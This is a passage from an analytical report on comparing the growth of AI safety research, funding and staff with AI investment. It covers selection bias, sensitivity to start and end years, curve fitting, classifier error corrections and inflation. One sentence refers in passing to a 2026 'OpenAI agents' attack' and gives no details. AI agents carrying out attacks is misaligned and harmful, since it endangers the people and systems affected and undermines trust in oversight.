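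The main difficulty is that programmes choose applicants who are already able and committed, so many would have entered the field anyway. Suppose a programme accepts 50 people, and two years later 40 of them work on safety. If 30 of the 50 strongest applicants it rejected also work on safety, the programme's effect is closer to 10 people than to 40. Even 10 may be too high, because the accepted applicants were probably a little stronger to begin with.

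Surveys of former participants add a second selection effect, because people whose careers went well are more likely to reply. If 25 of 50 former participants respond and 22 of them work on safety, the organisers can report that 88% of respondents do. If none of the 25 who didn't respond work on safety, the true figure is 44%.

A fairer method would be to choose at random among applicants near the cut-off and follow all of them, including those who weren't funded. Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 grants came slightly closer to this by looking separately at about eight projects that would have fallen below the cut-off without its money. After a year, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But the review didn't follow the roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants, some of whom may have found other funding and done the same research.

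Even a well-measured effect on people's careers would not show what they go on to achieve. A graduate who joins a safety team may replace an equally good candidate, in which case the field gains little. One who joins an AI company to work on safety may later move to capabilities work, or develop a training method that makes models both safer and more capable. A programme would have to track what its graduates produced and how well it worked to know whether they had made AI systems safer.

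## Comparing the growth rates on equal terms

Three series have data for every year from 2019 to 2025: corporate AI investment, Stanford HAI's responsible AI papers, and the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Investment is measured in dollars and the other two in papers, so comparing them can show which grew faster over those years, but not whether safety has enough money or staff.

### Three series over four periods

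Investment rose from $103.27 billion in 2019 to $581.69 billion in 2025, six years later, so its annual growth rate was

$$\left(\frac{581.69}{103.27}\right)^{1/6} - 1 = 5.63^{1/6} - 1 \approx 33\%$$

The same calculation for the other series and periods gives:

| Period | Corporate AI investment | Responsible AI papers | Safety papers, three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 33% | 29% | 109% |
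| 2021–2025 | 13% | 24% | 121% |
| 2023–2025 | 70% | 24% | 171% |
| 2025 alone | 130% | 19% | 101% |

Investment grew faster than responsible AI papers in every period except the one that starts in 2021. It grew much more slowly than safety papers over the three longer periods, but faster than both kinds of paper in 2025 alone. Someone could accurately quote 171% growth in papers against 70% in investment to argue that safety is catching up, or 130% growth in investment against 19% in papers to argue the opposite.

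No series on public discussion covers all four periods. The best substitute is the share of British listed companies' annual reports that mention AI as a risk, for which data start in 2020. That share grew faster than investment from 2023 to 2025, at 105% a year, but much more slowly than investment in 2025 alone, at 36%.

### How the first and last years change the result

The row for 2021–2025 looks different because investment peaked in 2021, then fell for two years. Growth looks slower when measured from that peak than from the 2023 low. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) warns that interest rates and investors' mood can move this series for reasons unrelated to AI.

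Much of the 2021 peak in investment came from mergers and acquisitions, which rose from $39.83 billion in 2020 to $175.36 billion in 2021 in Stanford HAI's data. The period from 2021 to 2025 is the only one in the table in which investment grew more slowly than the broad count of responsible AI papers. Private investment alone grew by 24% a year over that period, the same rate as the papers.

The table also leaves out two possible starting years. Responsible AI papers grew slightly faster than investment from 2020 (25% a year against 21%) and slightly slower from 2022 (30% against 32%).

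The final year matters even more. If the comparison stops in 2024, investment grew more slowly than responsible AI papers from every starting year between 2019 and 2023. From 2019, for example, the rates were 20% for investment and 31% for papers. Investment therefore leads this broad count of papers only when 2025 is included.

Investment grew in 2025 because the number of private investments rose by 56% and their average size rose by 46%, to $66.5 million. Measured by deals instead of dollars, investment still grew much faster than the number of responsible AI papers, but much more slowly than the number of safety papers.

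The safety count has a different weakness because it starts at only nine papers in 2019. If the classifier had found 18 that year, the annual growth rate to 2025 would be 86% instead of 109%. Nine extra papers in 2025 would change the rate by less than half a percentage point. The rate therefore depends heavily on how the classifier labeled a few borderline papers from 2019, when hardly anyone used today's vocabulary for AI safety.

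### Fitting a curve to all seven years

Using every year reduces the influence of the first and last values. The usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each series:

$$\ln y_t = a + bt, \qquad g = e^b - 1$$

Here $y_t$ is the value in year $t$, $b$ is the slope of the line and $g$ is the annual growth rate. A series that grows by a constant percentage forms a straight line on this scale, and the scatter of the points around the line shows how uncertain the rate is.

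| Series, 2019–2025 | Rate from first and last years | Rate from all seven years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI investment | 33% | 19% | −3% to 45% |
| Responsible AI papers | 29% | 28% | 23% to 33% |
| Safety papers, three conferences | 109% | 102% | 72% to 139% |

The fitted line reverses the growth ranking of investment and responsible AI papers. Investment's rate drops from 33% to 19% because the line takes into account the high values of 2020 and 2021 and the low values of 2023 and 2024, which the simple formula leaves out.

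The intervals matter more than the new ranking. Investment moved so unevenly that its trend could be anything from a slight decline to growth of 45% a year. Seven years of data are therefore too few to show whether it grew faster than the number of responsible AI papers. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the intervals treat each year as independent, while investment booms and slumps tend to last more than a year. The evidence that safety papers grew faster than investment is much clearer, since the bottom of their interval is well above the top of investment's.

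A fitted line estimates one growth rate for the whole period, so it would be slow to reflect a lasting change that began in 2025. Data from later years are needed to tell whether 2025 was a spike like 2021 or the start of faster growth.

### Classification errors when safety papers are rare

These rates take the paper counts as correct, but every classifier makes mistakes. They matter most when the category is small. Let $p$ be the true share of safety papers, $d$ the proportion of safety papers that the classifier detects, and $f$ the proportion of other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. The share it reports is

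$$q = dp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose that 1% of papers are about safety, the classifier detects 90% of them, and it wrongly includes 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 papers, 100 are about safety, and the classifier finds 90 of them. It also includes 198 of the other 9,900. The total is 288 papers, or 2.88%, which is nearly three times the true share. More than two-thirds of those 288 papers are not about safety.

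If $d$ and $f$ are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.0288 - 0.02)/(0.90 - 0.02) = 0.01$, or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

False positives also hide growth:

| True safety share | Reported safety share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
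| 10% | 10.8% |

The true share rises tenfold in this table, but the reported share rises less than fourfold. False positives may therefore cause a fast-growing count to understate the real growth.

The correction requires a precise estimate of $f$. In the example, the corrected share would be 1.6% if the false-positive rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, and 0.4% if it were 2.5%. To estimate a rate of 2% to within a quarter of a percentage point, researchers would have to hand-check about 12,000 papers that are not about safety, which few projects have the resources to do.

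Multiplying the reported share by precision, the proportion of reported safety papers that are about safety, and dividing by $d$ also gives the true share. Precision takes less work to measure, but it depends on how common safety papers are in the test sample. If half the papers in the sample were about safety, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 98%, and applying that figure to the full collection would give a corrected share of 3.1%, three times too high.

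In the three-conference count, the classifier labelled only 0.33% of 2019 papers as safety, so its false-positive rate that year can't have been higher than that. At the same rate, at most 41 of the 744 papers it labelled as safety in 2025 would be false positives. False positives can explain the growth only if the classifier made many more of them in later years, for example because researchers had begun to describe ordinary work in safety terms.

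A change in the detection rate is more plausible. If the classifier recognised 50% of the safety papers in 2019 and 90% in 2025, true growth would be about 89% a year instead of 109%. A constant detection rate, however low, makes the count too small but doesn't affect its growth rate.

The keyword search for responsible AI papers probably has the opposite problem and understates growth, because a fixed list finds a smaller share of the work as researchers adopt new terms. Stanford HAI's list for security includes "adversarial attack", "red teaming" and "safety", but not "jailbreak", "alignment" or "deception". Its other lists include broad terms such as "causality" and "justice", although people checked the most ambiguous matches and a language model checked the rest. If the search found 90% of the relevant papers in 2019 and 60% in 2025, the actual number of papers grew by about 38% a year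 rather than the measured 29%, which is faster than investment grew over the full period.

Investment figures depend on a classifier too. Quid finds AI companies by searching business descriptions and websites for "AI", "machine learning" and similar terms, so a software company may enter the data by rewriting its website. That could inflate measured growth in years when companies attract investors by calling themselves AI companies. About 6% of private deals had no disclosed value in each of 2024 and 2025, so the missing amounts should have little effect on growth between those years.

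### Publication delay and inflation

A paper reflects work that its authors did months earlier. Researchers submit to ICLR in the autumn for a conference the following spring, and they may have started the project well before that. An investment, by contrast, enters the data in the year of the deal. Comparing each year's investment with the next year's papers gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

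| Investment period | Investment growth | Paper period | Responsible AI papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | 20% | 2020–2025 | 25% | 96% |
| 2021–2024 | −11% | 2022–2025 | 30% | 149% |
| 2024 alone | 26% | 2025 alone | 19% | 101% |

With a one-year delay, investment grows faster than responsible AI papers only in the last row and never grows faster than safety papers. But this comparison leaves out investment's best year, 2025, which would be compared with papers from 2026. To match investment's 130% growth, safety papers would have to reach about 1,710 in 2026. ICLR and ICML had 999, so NeurIPS would need about 711. If NeurIPS had the same share of safety papers as the other two, it would have to accept about 8,500 papers in total, roughly 40% more than the average for ICLR and ICML that year.

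A one-year delay may also be too simple, because companies often spend money well after they raise it. A fair comparison of effort would need to date both research and spending to when people did the work.

Inflation affects only the dollar series. Before adjusting for inflation, investment grew slightly faster than responsible AI papers from 2019 to 2025. That lead disappears if prices rose by more than 22% over those six years, and US consumer prices rose by about a quarter. After adjustment, investment grew by about 28% a year, slightly slower than responsible AI papers. In the other three periods, the differences are too large for inflation to change which grew faster.

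Our World in Data uses consumer prices only as a proxy when adjusting investment for inflation. A price index for computing, which has become cheaper, might show investment growing faster than the unadjusted figures do. The amount of research in a paper can also vary. If researchers divide their work into smaller papers, the number of papers rises without a matching increase in findings.

Comparing safety spending with AI spending avoids most of this problem. Adjusting both with the same index lowers both growth rates but leaves safety's share unchanged.

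### Matching money, people and places

In the funding totals given earlier, recorded safety funding grew by 67% a year from 2014 to 2025, while corporate AI investment grew by 36% a year. The comparison is only rough because the safety figures start from a very small base and their definition changes over the period.

Most of the recent papers in the narrow safety count are about language models, so investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) is a better comparison than investment in all AI. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in generative AI grew by more than 200% in 2025, to $170.9 billion. The number of safety papers grew about half as fast that year.

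*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed data on the number of people working in AI safety, in the staff list discussed earlier. Its growth rate depends on a guess about past team sizes. The analyst assumed that every organisation had been its current size since the year it opened, whereas in the 2022 version the analyst had assumed that each one started with one person and grew steadily.

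Whether technical safety staff grew faster than investment depends on the assumption about organisations' past sizes. If the listed organisations were always their current size, they had 134 technical safety staff in 2019 and 604 in 2025, which is growth of 29% a year. If each started with one person and grew steadily, they had about 65 in 2019, and growth was 45% a year. Investment grew 33% a year over the same period.

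Organisations also tend to be added to the list late. A reader noticed that the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 in the earlier analysis to more than 100 in the new one, and suggested that the current total might also be too low. The analyst agreed that adding organisations was one likely cause of the revision, along with the change in assumption. If new groups take years to appear on such lists, the count for the latest year will always be too low and growth will look too slow.

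*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that non-technical staff grew by about 30% a year, but says that a straight line fits the data well. A single annual rate describes such a series badly, because adding the same number of people every year makes percentage growth keep falling. For example, 50 new people double a field of 50 but enlarge a field of 500 by only 10%.

Growth also differs by country. The country figures in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* imply that the number of safety articles grew by about 11% a year in the United States and 36% a year in China from 2019 to 2024. These figures use a much wider definition of safety research than the three-conference count. Worldwide corporate AI investment grew by 20% a year over the same period, faster than safety research in the United States but more slowly than in China.

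Comparing the two measures within each country shows a sharper contrast than the worldwide figures, which can hide very different national trends. In the United States, private AI investment rose by 160% in 2025, while Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers halved from 788 to 394. In China, investment rose by 32% and the paper count rose from 322 to 812. The US fall is suspiciously steep for one year, given that the worldwide count rose by 19%, and a change in how the data record authors' countries could explain some of it.

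### A sound procedure

A comparison that avoids these problems would follow six steps:

1. Fix the definition of safety, the quantity to compare it with and the years before looking at the results. Publish the results for other starting and ending years as well, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.
2. Compare money with money, people with people and papers with papers. Match the countries and the breadth of the two categories too.
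3. Have people classify a random sample of papers from each year without seeing the classifier's answers. Estimate the detection and false-positive rates separately for each year, then apply the correction.
4. Record money when organisations spend it, and adjust it for inflation if the other series isn't in dollars. For papers, show the result with and without a delay of about a year.
5. Fit a curve to all the years and report the uncertainty. If one growth rate fits badly, report separate rates for the periods before and after the change.
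6. Give the safety share and the absolute gap together. At the three conferences, for example, safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025, while the number of accepted papers on other subjects rose from 2,692 to 11,505.

The first step matters most in practice. An advocate can choose from six starting years, two definitions of safety, and two measures of investment (dollars or number of deals), so they can nearly always find a favourable comparison.

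### Missing data

Nobody can yet carry out the full procedure, because no yearly record of safety spending covers philanthropists, governments and companies and dates the money by when they spent it. Figures for company spending are the hardest to obtain.

Comparing staff growth would require adding a headcount for each past year to the safety list and finding a matching series for people who do capabilities work. Archived staff pages could supply some of the safety figures.

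The evidence on public discussion lacks a yearly count of articles about AI safety and of all articles about AI, from the same publications and with the same search terms. The count would have to run from 2019 through 2026 to include both the extinction warnings of 2023 and the reaction to the OpenAI agents' attack. Also missing are full-year investment figures for 2026 and a classified set of NeurIPS 2026 papers, which would help show whether 2025 was an exception.

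The easiest gap to fill may be in the data on the oldest papers. The three conferences accepted 16,042 papers from 2019 to 2022, and the classifier labelled only 114 of them as safety. Researchers could check all 114 in a few days, then read a random sample of the rest for safety papers the classifier missed. Concentrating the sample on robustness and reliability, where missed papers are most likely, would reduce the work further. These checks would show how much of the safety count's growth comes from its unusually low starting point.
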